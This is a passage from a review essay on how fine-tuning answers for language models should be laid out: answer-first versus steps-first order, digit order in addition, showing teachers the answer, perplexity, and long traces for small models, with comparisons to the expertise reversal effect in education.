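Local data was also more efficient. When it reasoned in steps, a model trained on neighbourhoods reached its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on all the variables at once, including the test pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy when answering directly, though it could eventually exceed it.

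Going through the steps was more accurate than answering directly when the results of more than three attempts were averaged. With only one or two attempts, it was less accurate, because the intermediate values in each attempt were random guesses. This matters less in mathematics problems, where an intermediate step usually has one correct value.

These findings don't show that related sentences should sit close together in a training answer. Each sample listed its variables in random order, so the results depended on whether two variables shared a sample, not on how near they were within it. Prystawski and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the models on worked solutions, and they consider their results less applicable when a model has examples of reasoning to follow.

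These findings help explain why a training answer should state its middle steps at all. Yao and colleagues' models also had difficulty combining facts they had learned separately, and naming the entity that connected the facts made this much easier.

### A shared description

The advice to keep related information together can apply to both students and models, but the similarity seems to be mostly in the wording. Separating information is thought to hurt students because they have to search for it and hold it in memory, but measurements of that load have given this explanation little support. A model could have trouble choosing among similar tokens in its context, or it could fail to connect two facts because they never appeared in the same training document. Moving a calculation closer to its explanation might help with the first problem but wouldn't fix the second.

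If the causes were the same, separation should harm weaker learners most. In *Reformatted Alignment*, Mistral was the stronger model, yet it lost more than LLaMA. This is only weak evidence that the causes differ, because there are doubts about Mistral's scores.

A better experiment would keep every sentence and calculation the same and vary only the text between them. One set of training answers could use neutral text, and another could use text of equal length filled with plausible but irrelevant numbers. If only the numbers lowered the model's scores, the cause would be difficulty choosing the right token rather than distance alone.

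## Order: where the answer, the steps and the digits go

Unlike moving a calculation closer to its explanation, moving the answer above the steps changes what the model has to work out, because it must then find the answer before it has written any working.

### What each order trains

As before, call the problem x, the steps r and the answer a. The two ways of splitting their joint probability give two training losses:

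Steps first: L = −log P(r | x) − log P(a | x, r)

Answer first: L = −log P(a | x) − log P(r | x, a)

With the steps first, the model learns to get from the problem to a solution and then to read the answer off that solution.

When training examples put the answer first, the model learns to answer from the problem alone, as it would if trained on answers without steps, and then to justify the answer it has already given. Steps that come after the answer can improve it only by changing the model's weights during training, so at test time developers can stop the model once it has answered and save compute.

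Learning to write "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens" may change how the model processes any problem about boxes. A justification that follows the answer can also affect the answer more directly. A transformer predicts each word of the justification using internal activity from earlier positions, including the one where it chose the answer, so training also adjusts that activity to help predict the later words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested this by comparing ordinary training with a version that blocks the adjustment. Small models such as GPT-2 prepared for later words much less on ordinary text than on an artificial task that required them to.

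### Adding from the right and from the left

Addition shows the effect of order clearly, because it is easy to see which digits depend on which. Take 138 + 467 = 605. Working from the right, 8 + 7 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 6 + 1 is 10, so you write 0 and carry 1, and finally 1 + 4 + 1 is 6. If aₜ and bₜ are the digits in column t, counting from the right, and cₜ is the carry into it, then

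sₜ = the last digit of aₜ + bₜ + cₜ, and cₜ₊₁ = 1 if aₜ + bₜ + cₜ ≥ 10, otherwise 0.

A model that writes the sum of 467 and 138 from left to right has to produce the 6 in 605 first. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so that column carries only if the ones column does. Changing 138 to 132 removes the carry from the ones column, which makes the total 599 and changes its first digit to 5.

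Writing the sum from right to left avoids this, even if the model never writes down the carries. Once it has written the 5 under the 8 and the 7, it can infer from those three digits that the column added up to 15.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that any addition method that writes the highest digit first needs access to every digit from the start, while one that writes the lowest first needs only two digits and a carry at a time. They then trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits, using four formats.

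| Format | How it presents 138 + 467 | Training examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 605 | Not reached (just over 85% with 10,000) |
| Reverse | 506 | About 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, from the right, then 605 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every column's sum in full, from the right, then 605 | 1,000 |

With reversed answers, the model went abruptly from failing at addition to near-perfect scores as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to 4,000. Digit order may not explain the whole difference from the plain format, because the reversed examples also had a dollar sign marking each end and the plain ones didn't. The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest examples, but each is more than 200 characters long, so 1,000 of them contain about four times as much text as 4,000 reversed sums.

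The model trained on reversed answers had not simply memorised sums, since it solved practically every sum containing any of the 500 numbers left out of its training data. When the researchers instead removed the digit 5 from the ones column, it solved only 66% of sums with a 5 there, compared with 76.7% for a model trained on plain answers with the same gap. Models also did badly on numbers longer than those in training, and even on a length missing from the middle of the training range. They seem to have learned how to add in the columns they had practised rather than a general method of addition.

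The order of whole steps mattered in subtraction. For 128 − 367, one scratchpad first compared the two numbers and swapped them if the second was larger. Another subtracted column by column and dealt with the negative result at the end. The version that compared first did considerably worse, and most of its errors came from misidentifying the larger number. The model had to make that judgement about the whole problem before it had written anything that could help.

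Pretrained models have mostly seen numbers in the usual order, and Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning them on answers with reversed digits could lower their accuracy.

### The order in which models learn the digits

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (January 2026) trained a transformer of the same size on a million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, and tracked its errors in each digit of the total. The model learned the thousands digit first and then the others in order down to the ones, whereas a person who adds from the right would probably master the ones column first. The model kept this learning order even when it had to write the ones digit first, and it learned faster overall when it wrote totals in the usual order than in reverse.

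Their explanation is that a model learns the easiest statistical clues first. If one of the four numbers begins with a 9, the total is probably large, which is a clue to its first digit. A single ones digit gives no clue to the last digit of the total, because the other three ones digits can make it anything. Similarly, in the parity problem, knowing all but one of the bits didn't help predict the answer.

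Once the model can partly predict the carries, the lower digits become easier to learn. If a column carries nothing to the next one, its digits add up to less than 10, so a 7 among them means that the result digit is at least 7. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The model's error rate on the lower digits then stayed near the 90% expected from guessing. The same happened when they kept the correct thousands digit but left it out of the loss. Larger models, and a pretrained model with a billion weights, also learned the digits from highest to lowest.

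A difference in tasks may explain why these results appear to conflict with the success of reversed answers in 2023. A column has 200 possible combinations of digits and carry when adding two numbers, and 40,000 when adding four. Reversing the answer may help most when the rule for each column is simple enough to learn without other clues. This is only a likely explanation, because the experiments also differed in how they chose their sums and how many they used. An order that leaves less to work out for each digit isn't always the one a model learns fastest.

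### When one step needs another

Some calculations are much less forgiving than addition. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, studied sequences in which each value depends on the one before. In one of them, the model adds the next input to a running total and resets the total to 0 if it falls below 0:

yₜ = max(xₜ + yₜ₋₁, 0)

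If any running total below 0 is replaced with 0, the inputs 3, −5 and 4 give the totals 3, 0 and 4. A model that writes these backwards has to start with the last 4, so it must work through the whole sequence without any earlier totals written down. It can't work out the earlier totals from the later ones either, because different negative totals all become 0.

On six tasks of this kind, with sequences of 20 values, models trained on the forward order got 99.6% to 100% of sequences entirely right, while those trained on the reverse order got 0.1% to 9.4%. The researchers also built a method for finding good orders automatically. It trains a small model briefly on a mixture of orders and picks the ones whose loss falls fastest. For multiplication, it arrived at the existing practice of writing the lowest digit first.

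Putting each step after the ones it depends on isn't always enough. In simulated systems where several quantities affect one another after a delay, Sato and colleagues found large differences in success even among orders that met this condition. Swapping two independent steps may therefore matter more in long calculations than in a word problem. Sato and colleagues also expect order to matter less in ordinary language, because common phrases give a model plenty of clues in any order. The near-zero scores therefore probably don't apply to worded solutions.

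The best order can also be the reverse of the order in which someone would follow the solution. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a map with several routes from a starting point, only one of which reaches the goal. To write the correct route forwards, a model has to look ahead to choose the right first step. If the training answer gives the route backwards from the goal, each point has only one possible next step.

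### Explanations after the answer

Some fine-tuning experiments found that steps work better after the answer, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained the small models GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B on multiple-choice questions. A larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had written a short explanation of each correct answer. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), OpenbookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could throw a baseball faster).

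Explanations helped in all nine combinations of model and collection, and always helped more when they came after the answer. The researchers then damaged the explanations to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the average over all nine combinations.

| Training answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
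| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 72.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key words from the explanation | 74.2% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar in meaning to the answer | 64.8% |

Shuffling the words after the answer did almost no harm, so these models can't have been learning a line of argument. They may have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, such as the link between strength and throwing. Words that only resembled the answer didn't help, so the extra text had to relate to the question.

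Models trained with shuffled explanations before the answer did very badly, but that doesn't prove that they needed coherent reasoning. On QuaRel, which has two options per question, they scored between 20.5% and 45.3%, when guessing would give about 50%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked most of the words instead of shuffling them, models frequently wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

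The comparison between the two orders has another weakness. In the baseball example, the explanation begins "The answer is B because", so a model trained to write the explanation first still gives its answer before its reasoning.

*Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two orders on 12 tasks, using GPT2-Large and T5-Large. Putting the answer first gave higher scores on most of them. On CommonsenseQA, GPT2-Large scored 56.4% with the answer first and 35.0% with the steps first, compared with 52.7% after training on answers alone. On GSM8K, putting the steps first gave a slightly higher score, 7.0% compared with 6.6%, a difference of only about five problems.

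Chen and colleagues suggest that putting the answer first makes a model concentrate on difficult questions. They argue that a model that gets an answer wrong has to invent a strange justification, which raises the loss because it is far from the correct one. But in ordinary fine-tuning the model is always given the correct answer before it predicts the justification, so it never has to justify a wrong one. They did find that the loss became higher on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, but the questions it got wrong may have had explanations that were harder to predict.

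### Reasoning after the answer in newer models

Newer models also answer somewhat better when told to justify their answer afterwards. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Accuracy rose in about 85% of their tests compared with asking for the answer alone. On GSM8K, asking for a justification worked slightly better (average score 21.8%) than asking for a summary (20.2%) or a confidence rating (21.1%).

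They then fine-tuned the ten open models on about 3,500 mathematics problems, with justifications each model had written itself. They masked the answer, so the loss covered only the text after it. Accuracy was still higher than with prompting alone in 73% of tests. This is good evidence that training on later text can improve an earlier answer. However, the main comparison is with the same models before fine-tuning, not with models trained on bare answers.

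The gains are smaller than they look from the headline average of 15.57%, because that figure is relative to scores that were often very low. For example, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on a hard competition counts as a 100% improvement. The 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 scored 34.3% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 35.8% when told to justify its answer afterwards and 36.0% after fine-tuning. In Sarwar and colleagues' experiment, a much smaller Llama model that wrote its steps first scored over 90% on the same benchmark.

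*Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (2025) extends the idea by training models to evaluate their own work after the point where an answer would normally end. The models stop at the usual point at test time, and their reasoning scores still improve. The training includes reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the position of the extra text alone.

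### When each order wins

The choice depends on how hard the answer is to find in one go and how reliably the model can write the steps. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability d when it answers directly, and gets each of n steps right with probability q. If one wrong step ruins the answer, writing the steps first is better when

qⁿ > d.

A weak model might have a q = 0.7 chance of getting each step right on a two-step question about everyday knowledge, so its steps lead to the right answer 49% of the time. If it can guess the answer correctly 55% of the time, it should answer first. A stronger model with q = 0.98 gets through six steps of arithmetic 89% of the time, but it may have little chance of getting the answer without writing out the steps.

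This fits most of the evidence. The small models of 2024 did better answering first on questions that needed little calculation, while capable models do far better on mathematics when they write the steps first. It also suggests choosing the order for each question. Chen and colleagues trained a model to do this, and it matched or beat both fixed orders on all 12 tasks. Answering first also saves time, since their models could answer at least 50 times faster without writing the steps.

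### Steps first on the page, answer first in the making

A model can settle on its answer before it writes the steps that lead up to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the reasoning changed the answer no more than 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the answer was often settled in advance. The same can be true of training data. If someone gives a teacher model the correct answer and asks it to write a solution, the steps will appear before the answer even though the model had the answer from the start.

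Developers regularly show the teacher the correct answer before it writes a solution, usually to get solutions to problems it can't solve. Lee, Lee and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied addition, measured the harm from this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They had Qwen3-8B write two solutions to each of 935 mathematics problems, one after seeing only the problem and one after also seeing the correct answer, which its reasoning had to reach. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

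On MATH-500, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%. The other copy scored 78.9%, 16.2 percentage points lower than the first. The gap was zero on the easiest problems in MATH-500 and grew to 27.2 points on AIME. Every solution was correct, so filtering by final answer could not have prevented this gap.

Solutions written with the answer in view tended to be shorter, but length didn't explain the difference in scores. When the researchers cut the other solutions to the same length, the model trained on them still scored 95.0%. More importantly, 47.4% of the solutions written with the answer in view stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the others.

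The researchers tested the effect of these early answers by training separate models on solutions with and without them. The model trained on early-answer solutions scored 64.2%, and the other scored 86.2%. They then deleted the line that first stated the answer from each early-answer solution, which removed about 1.4% of the text, and the score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. This is strong evidence that the position of one statement can matter, though deleting the line also changes the content a little.

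The damaged model also had more trouble finishing its solutions, which were longer than the other copy's. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. Its training solutions went straight to an answer that was already known, so they gave the model few examples of how to search for one.

Telling the teacher to derive the answer before stating it raised the student's score to 90.7%. Lee and colleagues describe this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, although their average scores give nearly three-quarters. With more neutral instructions, such as using the answer only as a final check, the student scored about 94% even though the teacher could still see the answer. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the teacher to justify the answer rather than from letting the teacher see it.

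The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. It also appeared in programming, at 9 to 10 points, but not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. In the 2024 studies, Wadhwa's group and Chen's both gave their teachers the correct answer, which could have put the steps-first order at a disadvantage. However, most of their questions were closer to the kind where the 2026 experiment found no harm.

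### The case for showing the teacher the answer

There is a respectable argument on the other side. Setting the two ways of splitting the probability equal to each other and dividing by P(a | x) gives

P(r | x, a) = P(r | x) × P(a | x, r) / P(a | x).

*RAVR* (2025) uses a proof to argue that showing a model the answer makes good reasoning easier to find. The proof is similar to the following calculation. Suppose a model writes a certain line of reasoning 10% of the time, and it leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while the model's reasoning on average does so 30% of the time. Once the model is shown the answer, the probability of that line of reasoning should rise to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 30%.

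The formula counts reasoning as good if it makes the correct answer likely. Reasoning that states the answer in its first line meets this standard perfectly, even if it derives nothing. A model told to reach a particular answer may also not follow the formula. RAVR partly guards against this by penalising reasoning that differs too much from what the model would write without the answer.

In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide more practical evidence for showing the answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from supplied passages. When the model's attempt failed, another model, given the passages and the correct answer, repaired it. A copy of the original Qwen3-8B then helped select the best versions for training.

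The trained model scored 58.4% on MuSiQue, compared with 56.2% after training on bare answers and 42.6% after training on the student's own correct solutions. On 2Wiki, a similar benchmark it hadn't trained on, the corresponding scores were 68.6%, 47.9% and 52.1%. The method also gave the final answer extra weight in the loss, so the gains can't be credited to the repairs alone. But an older method called STaR, which shows a model the answers to problems it failed and asks for a justification, also beat training on the student's own solutions on both benchmarks. In the mathematics experiments by Lee and colleagues, using failed problems this way lowered the score by 4 points.

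Part of the explanation may be that rescued solutions add difficult questions that are missing from a training set made only of the student's successes. The 16.2-point loss came from a comparison in which both sets covered the same problems. The tasks also differ in what the teacher has to supply. In MuSiQue, the passages contain the facts that support the answer, and the teacher only has to find and connect them. In mathematics, the teacher may have only a number to work towards. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) argues that invented justifications are most likely in this case, and proposes testing for them by giving the teacher a wrong answer and counting how often its reasoning arrives there.

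## Fitting the answer to the learner: familiar wording and level of detail

The best place for the answer depended partly on how strong the model was. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can do nothing for more advanced learners or even hold them back.

Cognitive load theory attributes this to redundancy. A beginner needs the line "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens", but someone who can already see that still has to read the line and check it against what they know, which uses up working memory. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines "expertise" here as narrow knowledge of the task, so this reader needn't be an expert in the everyday sense.

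### When guidance stops helping

In *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) had trade apprentices either study worked examples or solve problems. Inexperienced apprentices who studied examples did better on later tests and reported lower mental load. Once apprentices had more experience, solving problems worked better. *Learner experience and efficiency of instructional guidance* (Chandler, Sweller and Kalyuga, 2001) compared worked examples with letting trainees explore a complex task. The examples clearly helped beginners more, but that advantage disappeared after two training sessions.

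A classroom experiment shows how hard it is to establish a full reversal. Adeniji and Baker (2023), in *Effects of Worked Example on Students’ Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems*, taught simultaneous equations to 72 Nigerian students aged 14 and 15. Each student studied eight worked examples and solved a similar problem after each one. After seeing the solution for x = 2 + y and x + y = 8, for instance, they solved x = 1 + y and x + y = 7. They took tests before the lessons, straight afterwards and three weeks later. The researchers used the first test to divide them into a low-ability group of 29 and a high-ability group of 43. The low-ability group benefited more, and Adeniji and Baker report a full reversal for the high-ability group.

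However, every student studied the examples, so the experiment can't show that the stronger ones would have learned more from practice alone. Dividing students by their first score also exaggerates the contrast. Some low scorers were unlucky that day and would have improved on the next test without any teaching, while some high scorers would have scored lower.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, analysed 115 university students who had worked on six open-ended statistics problems, 57 with worked examples and 58 without. The examples helped students justify their claims with details from the problem, which helped them learn. This indirect benefit was larger for students who knew less beforehand. An earlier study with the same design had not found it.

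The best evidence for a reversal is a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, it covered 176 effect sizes from 60 studies and found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot did better with less (d = −0.428). If scores follow a normal curve, the average beginner with strong support would beat about 69% of beginners with weak support, but the average advanced learner with strong support would beat only about 33% of advanced learners with weak support.

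Some of this research varied how detailed a text was, which is closer to the choice facing someone who writes training answers. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites studies in which readers who knew little about a topic understood more from a more detailed text, while readers who knew enough understood more from a less detailed one.

### Familiar wording and perplexity

A training answer can suit a model in its level of detail, and also in its wording. Researchers usually measure how familiar the wording is by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

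PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [ log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ] )

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the four tokens in "That makes 12 pens". The perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If "yields" replaces "makes" and has a probability of only 0.05, while the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 3.6, although the answer is still 12 pens.

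*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) argues that models learn better from answers with low perplexity. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, both now old, on up to 1,000 problems at a time. Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K without this training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions. When Mistral trained on MATH algebra problems instead, its GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% with human solutions but rose to 55.3% with GPT-4's. Llama-2's GSM8K score hardly changed with either set of algebra solutions.

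GPT-4's solutions differ from human ones in more than familiarity, so Ren and colleagues also compared wordings of the same answer. GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 wrote an answer and then paraphrased it, and the researchers sorted the versions into a low-perplexity and a high-perplexity set. Training on the low-perplexity set gave higher scores in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 7.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.2 on algebra. With GPT-4's answers to GSM8K, for example, Mistral scored 60.0% after training on answers with a perplexity of 2.20 and 54.7% with a perplexity of 5.58.

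That is good evidence that wording matters, but the comparison seems to be between an answer and a rewrite of it, because the scores for Claude's low-perplexity set are identical to those for its original answers. A rewrite can also lose clarity or introduce mistakes.

In another test, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style. After training on the rewrites, it scored 51.0% on GSM8K, compared with 43.4% after training on the originals, even though it had produced usable rewrites for only about three-quarters of the problems. A stronger model's knowledge can't explain this gain, because the test used no stronger model.

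### Why low perplexity can mislead

An answer can have low perplexity even if the model would have been unlikely to write anything similar. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) noticed in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that repetitive or step-by-step answers often had low perplexity even on tasks where the model rarely answered that way by itself. Each word in such an answer is easy to predict once the answer has started.

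The researchers proposed self-aligned perplexity to deal with this. The model first answers a different question. They put that answer in the prompt as an example of style, then measure the perplexity of the candidate answer. In one example, Mistral-7B scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's ordinary answers. Claude's answers had the lower plain perplexity (1.96 against 2.09), but the step-by-step answers had the lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45), consistent with the GSM8K scores.

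The practical benefit was small. Using the measure to choose how to generate the answers gave an average score of 64.19% across all tasks, compared with 62.97% for the average method. Always using Claude came within 0.66 points of choosing by the measure.

Perplexity also penalises tokens that nobody could have predicted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, correct for this by adding the model's entropy H, its average surprise at that point in the text:

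φ = log p(token) + H

If a model considers 100 names equally likely, each has log p = −4.6 and H = 4.6, so φ is 0 and the name counts as normal for that model. If the model gives one word a 99% probability and the training answer uses another word with a 1% probability, log p is again −4.6 but H is about 0.06, so φ is about −4.5 and the word is an outlier. Zhang and colleagues found that a small number of these outliers, often conjunctions and transitional words, separate one writer's style from another's. They also found that when a model imitates its own style while looking at a given solution, the result can look right to a person but be statistically unlike the model's normal writing.

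### Wrong answers in familiar words

Familiar wording in a training solution can sometimes help a model more than a wrong answer hurts it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem, and chose one that reached the correct answer and one that didn't. They trained smaller models on the chosen solutions and on human solutions. They also had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. The table gives the highest score each model reached on 500 MATH problems during training.

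| Training answers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 30% |
| Human solutions, paraphrased | 20% | 37% |
| Model's traces, correct answer | 23% | 34% |
| Model's traces, wrong answer | 19% | 32% |

The traces with wrong answers beat the human solutions by only 2 points, or ten problems, which could be chance. The gap on GSM8K is much too large to be chance. Gemma-2-2B scored 29% with human solutions and 40% with wrong-answer traces, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% and 59%. Traces with correct answers did 1 or 2 points worse than those with wrong ones. But the correct traces covered a random sample of problems, while the wrong ones covered problems that the 27B model sometimes failed, so the wrong traces may have benefited from harder problems.

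A wrong final answer doesn't make the whole solution useless. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the 27B model's wrong-answer traces and ten of its correct-answer traces, and found that six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor faults, while four of the correct-answer traces had fundamental ones. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, if English and at least one of the two mathematics courses are compulsory. The model counted the three combinations with both mathematics courses three times and missed the six with only one, but still got the correct answer, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

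Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. Familiarity isn't enough on MATH either, since deliberately flawed traces were just as familiar to the model but lowered its score.

The paraphrased solutions test wording most directly because they keep the human reasoning. For the 9B model, the gain of 7 points is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. Yet paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, while Ren's group saw a gain of 5 points on GSM8K with a drop from 5.58 to 2.20. Either average perplexity doesn't reflect changes in the few words that matter, or the paraphrases helped in some other way, such as by making the solutions more uniform.

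### Separating wording from layout

This complicates claims about layout. When researchers ask a model to put solutions under headings, as in *Reformatted Alignment*, the model usually rewrites the sentences as well. Paraphrasing alone raised Gemma-2-9B's score by 7 points, so researchers can't credit a similar gain to added headings unless the wording stayed the same.

An experimenter could separate the two with four sets of training answers, here illustrated with the pens problem.

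| | Running text | Numbered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3 boxes at 4 apiece come to 3 × 4 = 12. Less the 5 given away, 12 − 5 = 7 remain. | 1. 3 boxes at 4 apiece come to 3 × 4 = 12. 2. Less the 5 given away, 12 − 5 = 7 remain. |
| Familiar wording | There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens in total. After giving away 5, Ana has 12 − 5 = 7 pens left. | 1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens in total. 2. After giving away 5, Ana has 12 − 5 = 7 pens left. |

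A simple program should add the numbers and line breaks, so that no sentence changes. A language model should paraphrase one sentence at a time, and a second program should check that the paraphrase keeps every calculation. Suppose the scores were 40% and 43% in the top row and 50% and 53% in the bottom row. Numbering would then add 3 points and the change in wording would add 10. A researcher who compared only the top left with the bottom right would credit all 13 points to "format".

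The experimenter should also measure how familiar the sentences are without counting the numbers or headings. A heading that appears in thousands of answers soon becomes easy to predict, which lowers the average perplexity even if the sentences are as unfamiliar as before. Leaving out the headings can't fully separate wording from layout, because a heading such as "Total pens" also makes the words after it more predictable. But the heading causes that effect, so it is fair to count it as part of the layout.

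### How finely to divide the steps

Level of detail is harder to study, because adding detail nearly always adds new words. In their 2024 experiments, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions as it normally would, write them step by step, or expand the human solution into detailed steps. For the distance between (0, 15) and (8, 0), GPT-4's ordinary solution states the formula, substitutes the numbers and simplifies. The step-by-step version has a separate step for assigning the four numbers to x₁, y₁, x₂ and y₂.

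| GPT-4's solutions | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, algebra | Llama-2-13B, algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7% | 42.8% | 30.2% | 15.0% |
| Step by step | 57.4% | 40.2% | 23.9% | 14.5% |
| Human solution, expanded | 50.6% | 39.6% | 22.3% | 11.0% |

The ordinary solutions were the shortest, at about 180 tokens for GSM8K and 329 for algebra. The expanded ones averaged 315 and 484. Scores fell in every column as the solutions got longer, but the expanded solutions also had to follow a human's approach, so detail may not be the only cause. The pattern also didn't hold in the 2025 example with Mistral, where step-by-step answers did better than Claude's ordinary ones.

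A little arithmetic helps to explain why finer steps don't always help. If a model gets a step right with probability q, splitting it into two steps with probabilities q₁ and q₂ helps only when

q₁ × q₂ > q.

If a model gets a step right 70% of the time, splitting it into two steps with 90% success each raises the overall chance of success to 81%. But if the model already gets the step right 98% of the time, both halves would need success rates above about 99% for the split to help. This suggests that weaker models should benefit from finer steps more often, provided that each split removes some of the difficulty. Assigning numbers to x₁ and y₁ in the distance problem only adds text, because the hard part stays as hard as before.

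### Long traces and small models

Much longer traces became common training data in 2025, after developers released models that reason at length. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested such traces on ten student models, all trained on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces that included reflection and checking, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. A separate comparison used one teacher with 72 billion weights and another with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, with each student's number of weights in billions (B) after its name.

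| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
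| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short traces were better for all five students with up to 3 billion weights, and long traces were better for all five larger ones. Some of the gaps are small. Qwen2.5-3B's gap is 3.1 points, and 1.3 of those come from a difference of two questions on the 30-question AIME. But a split by size that holds for all ten students is unlikely to be luck.

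The effect of teacher size was less consistent, as both 3B students did slightly better with the larger teacher. Mixing long and short traces helped them more. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when a fifth of the traces were long and the rest short, which was higher than with either kind alone.

Small models may learn less from long traces because of limited knowledge rather than size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has as many weights as the general 1.5B model but much more mathematical training, and long traces put it at a much smaller disadvantage. The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so small models may also have had trouble with the unfamiliar style of the long traces, as well as their length.

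### What expertise reversal predicts

Li and colleagues found that small models benefited least from long traces. If a longer solution counts as more guidance, the expertise reversal effect predicts the opposite, that small models should benefit most.

A long trace includes the teacher's doubts and false starts, though, so it isn't a more careful lesson. Learning from one is closer to exploring a task, as some of the trainees did, while learning from a short solution is closer to studying a worked example. Chandler and colleagues found that worked examples helped beginners more than exploring did, but that this advantage disappeared with experience. If we interpret the traces this way, the effect correctly predicts that small models should learn more from short traces and that training in mathematics should narrow the gap. But choosing this interpretation after seeing the results makes the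 match weak support for the theory.

The experiment with GPT-4's more detailed solutions is a fairer test, because all the versions present direct solutions and differ in how much they spell out. If the theory is right, the weaker model should gain from the extra detail. But both models lost accuracy, including Llama-2, which was much weaker than Mistral.

Even the larger models' better scores with long traces aren't strictly a reversal like the one seen in advanced students, who sometimes do worse with worked examples than with practice. Qwen2.5-32B scored 13.7 points lower with short traces than with long ones, but it may just have had less to learn from the short ones. The explanation for the effect in students is limited working memory, which doesn't apply to models.

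### Rewriting traces for the student

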